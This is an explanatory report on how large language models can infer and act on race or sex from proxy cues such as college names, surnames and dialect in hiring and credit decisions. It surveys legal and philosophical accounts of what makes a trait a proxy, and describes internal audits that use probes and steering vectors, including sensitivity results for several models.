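# Detecting Whether Large Models Use Protected Attributes Through Proxies

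## How a model can use race or sex without being told it

Employers increasingly use large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, to help decide whom to interview. Suppose such a model receives a résumé with no name, photograph or mention of race. The résumé shows an ordinary work history for an information-technology job and includes the line "Affiliations: Active Member, Howard University Alumni Tech Network". Howard is a historically Black university in the United States, so a reader who knows this will guess that the applicant is probably Black. A language model can learn the same association from its training text, and the association may then affect whether it recommends an interview.

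The line comes from an experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, in which Karvonen and Marks (2025) added it to anonymised résumés and varied the college. They compared Howard and Morehouse College, both historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. Race is the protected attribute here, meaning a characteristic, such as sex, age or disability, whose use in decisions the law restricts. The Howard line is a proxy in the loosest sense, an input that correlates with a protected attribute the model does not receive. Accounts differ on what else a proxy requires.

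Proxies can be much subtler than the name of a college. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) examined markers of identity in people's writing, sometimes just a few word choices, and found that models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants and higher salaries for women than for men. In *LLMs Infer Protected Attributes Beyond Proxy Features*, Staufer collected job recommendations from thousands of variations of a prompt and found that tone, spelling errors and local references changed them.

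### Why deleting the protected field does not blind the model

Researchers call removing race from the input "fairness through unawareness". Anyone can check that it has been done by reading the list of fields, but it fails because the remaining fields jointly carry much of the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on the problem, called such substitutes redundant encodings, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) dismissed unawareness as ineffective for the same reason.

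A model can infer race or sex by combining many features that each reveal little on their own. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female, far too small to identify anyone's sex. Suppose the average of some feature differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. Guessing someone's group from that feature alone is right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, but guessing from a hundred independent features of the same kind is right about 84% of the time.

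Real features overlap, so combining them usually gains less than that. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, asked language models to classify 10,000 Florida voters who had reported their own race. The sample had 2,500 voters from each of four groups, so random guessing would get 25% right. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 69.7% right from the surname alone and 76.0% from the surname and county. It got 82.8% right from the full name, and adding the county raised this by only one point, presumably because the first name had already provided most of the same information. If an employer removed the first name but left the surname and county, the model would still be right about three times in four.

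Removing the proxies as well does not solve the problem. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, imagines a law that forbids banks and employers to use an applicant's zip code or attendance at a women's college such as Wellesley. Their models would then use other traits that correlate with race and sex, though perhaps slightly less well. Hellman points out that this would happen without ill will, because the models select whatever predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, consider this result virtually inevitable when the protected attribute carries predictive information that the permitted data cannot capture more directly.

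Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs may be worth doing, but it does not guarantee that the predictions stop tracking race. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, simulates 5,000 people in two groups. Each person has some underlying ability to repay a loan and a proxy, such as a zip code, that depends on both ability and group. A model given ability, group and proxy predicts repayment rates that differ between the groups by 0.105. A model given only the proxy predicts a larger difference, 0.147, but that model also lacks the measure of ability. The simulation's equations imply that removing only group would leave a gap of roughly 0.04. This fits with *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025), which shows in theory and on data that leaving the attribute out can reduce discrimination.

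These arguments were developed for models that learn from records of who repaid a loan or who reoffended. A language model that screens résumés may not have been trained on the employer's records at all. Its training text mentions people alongside their ethnicity and colleges alongside their history. A model that predicts such text well will have learned these associations before it receives any résumé, so deleting a column from the employer's database doesn't remove them.

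### From text to activations

A language model first splits the résumé into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model computes an update for every token from that token's list and the lists of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's list. The numbers at the word "Network" can therefore reflect "Howard" a few words earlier, along with whatever the model learned about Howard in training. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token. The screening decision is "Yes" or "No", whichever is more probable.

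The list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text is an activation. It helps to picture each activation as a point in space, with one coordinate for each number. Concepts often appear to vary along a straight line in this space, and researchers call such a line a direction. The usual way of finding one is to run two groups of texts through the model and subtract one group's average activation from the other's:

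direction = average activation for group A − average activation for group B

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two. Résumés with names common among Black applicants have an average activation of (3, 1), and those with names common among White applicants have an average of (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so race varies along the first number in this toy model. If the Howard résumé, which has no name on it, produces (2.8, 4), its first number is close to the Black average of 3. However, if one set of texts is also more formal than the other, the direction will partly represent formality.

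Three tools use this picture. The first is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read an attribute from a model's activations. In the toy model, the rule "first number above 2" would work as a probe. *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) trained probes on three models to tell which of five racial groups a sentence was about, and the probes were right about 75% of the time.

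Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the output changes. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a direction for expertise from sentences typical of experts and of novices. Steering Meta's Llama-3-8B towards the novice end cut the share of candidates it would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%.

Concept erasure changes the activations so that a given class of classifiers can no longer predict an attribute from them. In the toy model, one could set the first number to 2, the midpoint, for every résumé. Karvonen and Marks apply essentially this edit to directions for race and gender.

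### Inferred, encoded, used

Arguments about proxies often conflate three questions: whether the attribute can be inferred from the input, whether it is encoded in the activations, and whether the output depends on it. Dasanaike's percentages are evidence only about inference. They show that the models can work out race when asked to, but a hiring prompt contains no such request. A probe can provide evidence about encoding. Testing dependence requires changing something, such as the input or the activations, and checking whether the output changes.

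The answers can differ for the Howard résumé. If a small model's training text hardly ever mentioned Howard, its activations may represent Howard as one more college name. In that case, race is not encoded in the activations, even though an informed person can infer it from the résumé.

A larger model probably does encode race. If a probe confidently classifies the résumé as a Black applicant's, but the model gives "Yes" the same probability when Georgetown replaces Howard, then the model encodes race but, on this test, does not appear to use it. Similarly, when Fuentes and Mueller changed only the race or gender that a user stated, the model's internal score for the user's expertise changed, but the reading level of its answers barely did. Steering along the same direction did change hiring answers, however, so a null result on one task is weak evidence about another.

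Suppose that swapping the colleges does change the answer. The two résumés are a matched pair, meaning two inputs that are identical except for the cue under test, so the result establishes that the output depends on the college line. Whether it depends on race is less clear. A college also signals prestige, region and academic focus, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, although they picked colleges of broadly comparable standing in the same two cities. The effect of the word "Howard" might pass through the model's internal representation of race, its representation of prestige, or both. When an input affects the output through an intermediate variable such as these, the process is called mediation. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured the historically Black colleges, but we cannot determine from the swap alone which representations mediated the effect.

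That finding may surprise readers who expect a model to repeat the prejudices of human employers, but it is not isolated. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models candidate profiles that explicitly stated race, sex and disability. Models trained to follow instructions and human preferences selected female candidates 13% more often than otherwise identical male ones and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often. Since a model can use a protected attribute to favor or disfavor a group, an audit that checks only for bias against the group expected to be harmed can miss it.

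There are two kinds of audit. An input-output audit, or black-box audit, changes a model's inputs and records its outputs, as the college swap does. Anyone who can submit résumés can run one. An internal audit, or white-box audit, reads or changes the model's activations or its weights, which are the numbers set during training and applied to every text. This requires access that a vendor may not grant.

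### Two legal categories and four positions

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer rejects an applicant for being Black. European law has a similar concept called direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts and Binns, 2024) explains that defendants in direct discrimination cases generally cannot offer an objective justification.

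Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral rule. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the US Supreme Court described such practices as "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer can answer a US claim by showing that the practice relates to job performance. The nearest European category is indirect discrimination.

Disparate impact is under political pressure in the United States. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, stresses in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Civil Rights Act's disparate impact provisions cover hiring by AI. The commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on disparate impact, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Which category a case falls into therefore matters more, and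 the Howard résumé does not clearly fit either one. The employer's rule never mentions race, but the model may have inferred race and acted on it.

There are four positions on how to tell whether a model uses race or sex without being told it. Hellman argues that we must first settle what "proxy" means, which requires an account of what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others. Another position is that internal audits reveal what output tests miss. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) take this view in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* because, in four simulated tasks (trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis), steering indicated substantial dependence on protected attributes even where input-output tests suggested little or none. Sceptics reply that a model need not use the information it encodes, so finding race in its activations,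 or changing its output by altering them, may reveal little about how it reached its decision on an actual résumé. Others would test only inputs and outputs, because it is the decision that affects the applicant.

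## When a trait counts as a proxy

An auditor may find a direction for race in the model that processed the Howard résumé and show that steering along it changes the answer. On the view that "proxy" must be defined first, the auditor still cannot conclude that the model used Howard as a proxy for race, because the auditor has not established what relationship between a college and a race would make the college a proxy for the race.

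Hellman calls this the hard proxy problem, a term from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, who distinguishes it from the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a model. Hellman groups existing answers into three families, by whether they emphasise a statistical pattern, a history of discrimination or someone's intention, and tests each on two cases.

In the case of the Facebook support group, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information. The insurer's algorithm doesn't use genetic test results, but it does use membership in a Facebook group for people with a particular genetic disease. In the case of unintentional redlining, a bank is not allowed to consider race. Its algorithm, which learned from data without racial labels, uses zip codes to predict who will repay, so Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately lose access to loans. Group membership and zip code both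 seem like proxies, but on Hellman's reading, none of the three families covers both cases.

### The statistical account

Prince and Schwarcz call a trait a proxy if it predicts the target (what the decision-maker wants to know) because it correlates with the protected attribute. One can test this by holding the attribute fixed and checking whether the trait still predicts the target. Here are invented figures for 1,000 life insurance applicants, 200 of whom carry a harmful genetic variant.

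| Applicants who later make a claim | In the Facebook group | Not in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 32 of 80 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| Non-carriers | 2 of 20 (10%) | 78 of 780 (10%) |
| Everyone | 34 of 100 (34%) | 126 of 900 (14%) |

An insurer that saw only the bottom row would charge members more. But among carriers, members and non-members make claims equally often, and the same is true among non-carriers. Membership predicts claims only because it helps identify carriers, so it is a proxy for genetic information.

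A trait need not be a proxy for everything it correlates with. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Charging members more for insurance would disproportionately harm African Americans, but they think membership would probably not be a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race.

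Zip codes behave differently. These figures, also invented, are for 800 borrowers.

| Borrowers who default | Zip code A | Zip code B |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 300 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| White | 16 of 100 (16%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Everyone | 76 of 400 (19%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |

The gap between the zip codes is ten points overall and still eight points within each race. Hellman explains that zip codes also track wealth and income, which themselves predict repayment. Hellman concludes that the zip code is not a proxy for race on the statistical account, although many people would say it is.

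That conclusion assumes a strict reading of the account, in which the trait must predict *only* through the attribute. Prince and Schwarcz require only that the usefulness of the practice derive "at least in part" from its disparate impact. In the table, two of the ten points disappear when we hold race fixed, which might be enough to make zip code a proxy. It might not be enough if the bank also had data on income and wealth, since race might then add nothing to the prediction.

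A test of the model's internals cannot replace these tables, because the tables record who made claims and who defaulted. The insurer's model might simply add a fixed amount to every member's premium, with no representation of genes, and membership would still be a proxy. Conversely, a language model might infer race from a college and act on a stereotype that doesn't predict job performance. An internal test might detect this, but it is hard to classify under the statistical account because the inference doesn't help an employer find good workers.

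An experiment on training would come closer to the statistical account. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, suggests running the same learning algorithm on some data sets in which the trait correlates with the attribute and others in which it does not. If only the first kind produces models that use the trait, the correlation presumably caused the use. Tschantz warns that there is no standard way to remove the correlation from the data. An auditor of a large language model would also have to pay to train it several times.

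### History and intention

Hellman proposed, and later criticised, an account on which a trait is a proxy if it correlates with the attribute and a history of discrimination or injustice explains the correlation. This account handles redlining well, since past discrimination plausibly explains why zip codes correlate with race. But it fails for the Facebook group, because people with a genetic disease and their families would seek each other out even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

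Johnson's account, as Hellman reports it, is similar but does not require the trait and the attribute to correlate today. On this account, a trait is a proxy if discrimination against the group set off the chain of causes that led the decision-maker's use of the trait to pick out the people it does. If Johnson is right, a probe is a poor tool for finding proxies, because it can detect only a present association between activations and the attribute. Attending Howard would probably qualify as a proxy, since historically Black colleges educated students whom other colleges excluded. An auditor would have to learn that from the history of American education, whatever the probe showed.

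On the intentional account, a trait is a proxy only if someone chose it to select people by the protected attribute. Hellman finds this view in US constitutional law, notably in the Supreme Court's 1979 *Feeney* decision on hiring preferences for veterans. Neither the insurer nor the bank had such an aim, so neither case involves a proxy. Machine learning would then produce almost no proxies, except where a person deliberately told the system to use one. The evidence would be in emails, design documents and the employer's instructions to the model. Finding race in the activations could at most prompt someone to ask for those documents.

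### Why Hellman calls "proxy" a normative label

Hellman concludes that all three families describe real uses of the word and that no facts about the word determine which is correct. Hellman suspects that readers who consider the Facebook group are really asking whether the law should treat membership as if it were genetic information. In the sense of "proxy" that Hellman thinks we care about, a trait is a proxy for an attribute if we should treat decisions based on the trait as though they were based on the attribute. Such decisions face the same heavy burden of justification as decisions based on race or sex, and some can meet it.

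Johnson intends to give a descriptive theory, but treats the feeling that a case is "morally dubious" as evidence of a proxy. Hellman replies that a theory built on such intuitions may instead be about the normative question. The reply seems fair, but it shows only that Johnson's method cannot separate the descriptive question from the normative one, and another method might.

Whether something should count as a proxy depends on the practice. If Sarah cannot attend a meeting of her club, she may appoint Paul to vote as her proxy, whether or not he resembles her. If the rules instead let the club's president choose who casts Sarah's vote, the club may call that person her proxy, but Hellman denies that the vote should count as Sarah's, because voting is supposed to be an exercise of her own autonomy. Hellman uses this comparison to argue that we need an account of discrimination before we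 can decide which traits count as proxies.

People disagree about whether discrimination depends on the reasons decision-makers take themselves to have or on what caused the decision. Hellman imagines Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a factor in hiring but hires Jane over Jamal after unconsciously judging Jamal less qualified because he is Black. Jack discriminated by race on the causes view but not on the reasons view. If the reasons view is right, only the intentional account of proxies is possible, and software hardly ever uses proxies, although Hellman leaves open whether some algorithmic processes are enough like acting for a reason to count. All three families of accounts remain possible on the causes view.

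Hellman accepts the causes view and holds that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds tends to express that they are inferior. On this account, a trait is a proxy if the protected attribute is causally connected to it, the trait affects the decision, and using the trait expresses much the same thing as using the attribute. Attendance at Wellesley is therefore a proxy for sex, since excluding graduates of a well-known women's college expresses roughly what excluding women does. Zip codes are harder to classify. A preference for applicants whose parents did not go to college is not a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to admit more Black and Latino students.

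An internal audit is most useful for the causal part of this view. If a model represents the applicant as Black and that representation lowers the applicant's chance of an interview, the case resembles Jack's unconscious perception of Jamal. But measuring activations cannot establish what excluding Howard graduates expresses, because that depends on what people understand by Howard.

### Definitions by association and influence

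Computer scientists have tried to define proxies precisely enough for software to find them. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) say that a program uses a proxy if the result of some step between its inputs and its output is strongly associated with the protected attribute, and changing that result can change the output.

The main example is a shop that infers which customers are pregnant from purchases such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotions, and sends them advertisements for baby products. To hide this, the shop also sends the advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at advertisements. If half of the pregnant customers and half of the others look at advertisements, and the shop targets the pregnant customers who look and the others who don't, then half of each group receives the advertisements, and receiving them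 is unrelated to pregnancy. An auditor could change the purchase data and find that it affects who receives the advertisements, but the shop might have an innocent reason for using that data. To see that the shop infers pregnancy, the auditor would have to look inside the program.

Datta and colleagues require the association between a proxy and the protected attribute to run in both directions. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. Someone's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex doesn't reveal their locker number, so the number is not a good proxy for sex. The locker room is a good proxy, and a program can work out the room from the locker number.

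By the same reasoning, the line about Howard is a weak proxy for race. Most Black applicants did not go to Howard, so knowing that an applicant is Black does little to help predict whether the line will appear. But if a model combines the college, the name and the address into an estimate of whether the applicant is Black, that estimate could be a strong proxy. It would exist only inside the model, so a list of suspicious inputs would not include it.

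Datta and colleagues measure the influence of a step in a model's computation by replacing its result for one person with its result for another person drawn at random, then calculating how often the output changes. In a language model, a probe could estimate how strongly a direction in the activations is associated with race, and replacing the activation along that direction could estimate its influence. This corresponds only roughly to their method, because their experiments used decision trees, random forests and linear models, which have explicit steps to examine.

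Datta and colleagues also prove that a definition must consider the model's internals, not just which outputs go with which inputs, if it is to satisfy four conditions. A model that is influenced by the attribute as an input should count as using it. The model should still count if the attribute is replaced with a perfect substitute computed from the other inputs. Adding an input that the model ignores should make no difference. A model whose inputs are all unrelated to the attribute should not count.

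Suppose a model's score is y + z − x, where z is the protected attribute, x always equals z, and y is unrelated to both. The score depends on z, so the model uses the attribute. If z is instead computed from x, the score becomes y + x − x, which should still count as using the attribute. But y + x − x equals y, and a model that outputs y alone should not count.

Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making the definition depend on how the program is written. "y + x − x" contains a step that tracks the attribute and "y" does not, even though both give every applicant the same score. This is an argument for internal audits, but the finding then depends on how the auditor divides the computation into steps, and a neural network has no marked divisions between steps.

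*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) solves this problem for models whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. It counts any part of the sum as a component, including fractions of its terms. A component's association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the whole score. In the invented example below, Z is the attribute, N is unrelated to it, and both have a variance of 1.

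| Component | Formula | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 3N + Z | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Second term | −N + 3Z | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whole score | 2N + 4Z | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Half the first term plus the second | 0.5N + 3.5Z | 0.98 | 0.625 |

If the auditor requires an association of at least 0.95 and an influence of at least 0.6, only the last component is a proxy. Checking each term separately, and then the final score, would miss it. Equal average scores would not rule out a proxy either. Yeom and colleagues imagine someone "repairing" a racially discriminatory policing model by lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the averages match. The original calculation remains a component of the repaired model, and it still harms the members whose scores stayed the same.

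Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, take a different approach. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and label as proxies some of the variables that the protected attribute influences. A model discriminates by proxy if its predictions would change when we set the proxy to a different value and let everything downstream of it change too:

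P(prediction | do(proxy = p)) ≠ P(prediction | do(proxy = p′)) for some values p and p′

Here "do" means that we set the value ourselves rather than observe it. Suppose a proxy raises some other feature by 2, and the model gives that feature a weight of 3. The proxy then indirectly raises the prediction by 6. If the model gives the proxy itself a weight of −6, the two effects cancel, and by this definition there is no proxy discrimination. Deleting the proxy from the inputs would have left the indirect effect in place. Datta and colleagues' definition could still flag the corrected model, because the model contains an influential step that tracks the attribute. Better measurements would not resolve this disagreement between the definitions.

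Kilbertus and colleagues' test needs a causal graph, which an internal audit cannot supply. Attending Howard may affect an applicant's first job and professional contacts, and the test would let these change along with the college. Replacing only the college line on a résumé leaves the job and contacts unchanged, and steering changes only the model's activations.

Some traits that are associated with a protected attribute and influence a model's output are ones that hardly anyone would object to. Tschantz gives the example of predicting who will get sickle-cell anaemia from a genetic test for the variant behind it. The test result is associated with race and strongly influences the prediction, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race. Association also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent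 in Georgia and strong in Atlanta, and asks which of these should count for software that a company markets worldwide but that employers mostly use in Atlanta. An auditor training a probe faces the same question about which texts to use.

Tschantz sorts definitions of a proxy by the relationships they require. The two basic relationships are that the trait can predict the attribute and that the model uses the trait, a distinction that Weerts and Binns adopt. Other definitions add that outcomes differ between groups, or that the model uses the trait *because* the trait predicts the attribute. Tschantz finds no combination that is clearly necessary and sufficient, and concludes that the term "proxy" covers a cluster of related concerns. The term is more apt when more of these relationships hold and when they are stronger.

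The formal work supports Hellman on one point, because each definition leaves a normative decision to people. Datta and colleagues assume a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a human expert who decides whether a detected use is acceptable. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt an input whose use is a business necessity, and Kilbertus and colleagues let the modeller choose which variables to call proxies. But their work also shows that people who disagree about what a proxy is can use the same measurements. An auditor can report how closely a component tracks race, in which population, and how often it changes the decision.

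### When the trait may be part of race

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article on the California Law Review's website, points out that each way of defining a racial proxy assumes something about how race relates to the proxy. The accounts above mostly assume that race and the college are separate things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that we can generally separate them this way.

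A well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s found that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but that the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A standard causal analysis treats sex as a cause of the choice of department, and estimates what would happen if we changed an applicant's sex but held the department fixed. This requires modularity, the assumption that we can change one part of the causal system without changing the rest.

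Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails for social categories. Beliefs and practices such as believing in the resurrection and attending Mass together make up Catholicism, so being Catholic does not cause them in the way that a thrown rock causes a window to break. A single Catholic might never go to Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now, and we could not assume that being Catholic would have the same effects. In the same way, they argue, the fact that mathematics departments attract mostly men is part of what sex means in our society.

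Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of attached earlobes to argue that sex is not just a bodily trait with many social effects. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but we would not regard this as the special wrong of sex discrimination, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. We would if people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and treated as unsuited to it. On this argument, social patterns make sex a category worth protecting, so an analysis that removes them to isolate "sex itself" is no longer about sex.

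The Howard résumé raises the same difficulty. If we change the applicant's race from Black to White but keep "Howard University", that line no longer has the same social meaning, so "change race, hold all else fixed" may have no clear meaning. A decision based on Howard might even be a decision based on race, with no proxy involved. In *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) describes as an under-appreciated puzzle the question of when a decision based on a factor correlated with race is a decision based on race.

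One worry about the constitutive view is that people could change their race by choosing a different college. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) reply on its behalf in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that many features jointly make up someone's race, so changing one need not change the whole. A White student who attends a historically Black college remains White, but the choice still has a racial meaning.

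Other philosophers and social scientists try to save the causal test by varying something easier to change than race. Mossé and colleagues describe proposals to vary the decision-maker's perception of race, the signals of race, or one constituent of race at a time, and find them all inadequate. But varying perception suits a language model quite well. The model has no direct contact with the applicant, so an auditor can ask whether its inference about race affected the answer without imagining the same person with a different race. The auditor would still have to show that the representation being tested is about race rather than something else, such as prestige.

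Mossé and colleagues propose treating race as a more abstract description of its constituents. They give the example of a bird that has learned to peck at red things. It pecks at an object because the object is red, or because it is crimson, and the two explanations are compatible. Turning a red object blue also changes its shade, but this is not a problem as long as every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the pecking, a condition they call causal consistency. Similarly, race can cause worse treatment if the different ways of changing its constituents have roughly the same effect. Someone still has to specify the constituents, but doing so makes the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it.

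An auditor could test a hiring model for something like causal consistency by swapping names, swapping colleges and steering the model along a direction for race. If all three shift the probability of "Yes" by similar amounts, it is reasonable to describe the model as responding to race. If swapping the college shifts the probability but swapping the name does not, the model may be responding to something more specific about Howard University. Neither result could establish whether attending Howard is part of being Black.

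Hellman thinks we can often leave that question open. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, we should treat the refusal as disability discrimination whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. The dispute matters in practice only for traits that are part of race on the constitutive view but are not proxies in Hellman's normative sense.

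## The case for auditing a model from the inside

Whichever definition of a proxy auditors adopt, they will usually need to find out whether a model's decisions depend on race or sex. The obvious method is toswap Howard University for Georgetown, or a typically Black name for a typically White one, and see whether the answer changes. But a swap tests only the cue the auditor thought of. If the decisions depend on the applicant's neighbourhood, hobbies and turns of phrase but not on the college, swapping the college won't change the answer, and the auditor will miss the dependence.

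Cyberey and colleagues contrast testing for gender with an easier case, in which an employer wants a model to reject applicants who lack a required PhD. An auditor can try every level of education because there are only a few. An auditor can't list every cue for gender, because many words besides "he" and "she" carry some information about it. A model may also respond to a combination of cues that have no effect individually, and twenty cues, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. Cyberey and colleagues also worry that vendors will train their models to pass the swap tests they expect without removing the underlying dependence on gender.

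An internal audit might not require the auditor to know which words the model uses to infer a person's gender. If the model combines many cues into one internal estimate of gender, the auditor can change that estimate directly.

There is some evidence that directions combine cues in this way. Karvonen and Marks computed their race directions from synthetic scenarios that indicated race through names or stated it outright. Editing the activations along those directions also reduced the bias that the college line triggered in real résumés, which would be surprising if the directions represented only names. Cyberey and colleagues tested a gender direction on first names from US Social Security records. In four models, a name's position along the direction correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the percentage of babies given that name who were girls. However, they measured the position after prompting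 the model to state the name's gender, so the result does not show that the model infers gender when assessing a loan.

The auditor also has to choose the texts used to compute the direction. This is easier than listing every cue, because the texts only need to vary enough for the direction to generalise, but a poor choice can still distort the audit.

### How to measure sensitivity by steering

Cyberey and colleagues propose an audit that starts with a requirement, for example that a bank's model should not let gender affect its credit ratings. The auditor then finds a direction for gender, steers the model along it and measures how fast the rating changes.

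To find the direction, they use a method from an earlier paper. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, showed models sentences about people and asked for the gender of the person described. For each sentence, they calculated a disparity score from the probabilities that the model gave to female and male words as its next word:

s = P(female) − P(male)

Sentences that score above 0.05 go into the female set, those that score below −0.05 go into the male set, and the rest count as neutral. The scores come from the model's own answers, so nobody has to label the sentences.

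The simplest direction would be the difference between the average activations of the female and male sets. Cyberey and colleagues refine this by first subtracting the average activation of the neutral sentences, to remove whatever all the sentences have in common. They then give more weight to sentences with more extreme scores, so that a sentence scored as barely feminine counts for little. After scaling both weighted averages to the same length, they subtract one from the other.

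They repeat this at every layer and use a separate set of sentences to choose among the resulting directions. A good direction should separate sentences with positive disparity scores from those with negative scores. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between a sentence's position along the chosen direction and its disparity score was 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the plain difference in averages. The refined method had the higher correlation in six of the eight models in the 2025 paper, and there was little or no difference in the other two.

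For race, Cyberey and colleagues used texts in two dialects, African American Language and White Mainstream English. The resulting direction runs from texts the model associates with White writers to texts it associates with Black writers.

The next step moves each activation to a neutral point and then steers it. If h is the activation, h₀ the average activation of the neutral texts and u the direction scaled to length 1, then:

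ρ = (h − h₀) · u

h′ = h − ρu + λv

ρ measures how far the activation already lies towards one end of the direction. Subtracting ρu removes this component, so all applicants start from the same position along it. The vector v points the same way as u but has a length suited to the model, and λ is a number from −1 to 1 that the auditor varies.

In the toy model from the start of the report, the first of the two numbers varied with race, and the Howard résumé had the activation (2.8, 4). Suppose the neutral texts average 2 on the first number. Then ρ is 0.8, and subtracting it from the résumé's first number gives the neutral point (2, 4). If v is (1, 0), setting λ to −1 gives (1, 4), near the average for White applicants, and setting λ to 1 gives (3, 4), near the average for Black applicants. None of these steps changes the second number.

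The length of v determines how far a given λ moves the activation. Cyberey and colleagues set it using held-out texts, dividing the range of positions along the direction, from strongly male to strongly female texts, by the range of disparity scores for the same texts. A λ of 1 then moves the activation by about the distance that corresponds to a disparity score of 1, so λ means roughly the same thing in different models.

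Finally, the auditor runs each application with λ at −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1, records the output each time and fits a straight line:

output ≈ a + Sλ

The slope S is the sensitivity score. If the probability of "Yes" were 60% at −1, 62% at 0 and 64% at 1, the score would be 2 percentage points. The model meets the requirement if the size of S is below a tolerance that people have to choose. Geometrically, a model that passes has a gender direction at roughly a right angle to the direction that determines its credit ratings, so moving along the gender direction barely changes the ratings.

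The score is the change in output per unit of λ, so moving λ from −1 to 1 changes the output by about twice the score. An ordinary swap measures the whole gap between the male and female versions of an application. Because the two measurements are not on exactly the same scale, a score of 4 and a gap of 2 do not establish that the swap missed half of the bias.

### Credit scores that hardly react to the word "female"

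In the credit-scoring test, Cyberey and colleagues turned the records of 1,000 loan applicants from a German data set into text and asked each model whether the applicant was a "Good" or "Bad" credit risk. They measured the probability of "Bad" as a share of the combined probability of both answers. For the explicit swap, they changed the applicant's stated gender. For steering, they set the stated gender to "unknown" and changed gender only inside the model. In a third test, they left out the stated gender and inserted first names.

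The table gives the results in percentage points for three models. Negative numbers mean the model was less likely to rate women as bad risks. The second steering direction comes from a different collection of texts, whose authors had stated their gender.

| Model | Stated gender | Steering, first direction | Steering, second direction | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
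| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

Llama-3.1-8B best shows what an internal audit can add. An auditor who only swapped "male" and "female" would find a gap of 0.69 points and might reasonably approve the model. Steering indicated a much larger dependence, and the names then produced a gap of 4.26 points without any change to the model's internals. Because the two results agree, it is harder to dismiss the steering result as an artefact of changing the activations.

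The explicit swap was misleading in another way for Fin-Llama3-8B, a model adapted to finance. It suggested that the model slightly favoured men, but both steering directions and the names suggested that it favoured women. This may be because models have learned to treat an explicit statement of gender differently from a hint, although Cyberey and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, is an exception. Steering along the first direction gave −1.17. The paper lists the explicit gap as −1.30 in one table and −1.78 in another, but both are larger in magnitude than the steering result, so steering revealed nothing that the simple swap had missed.

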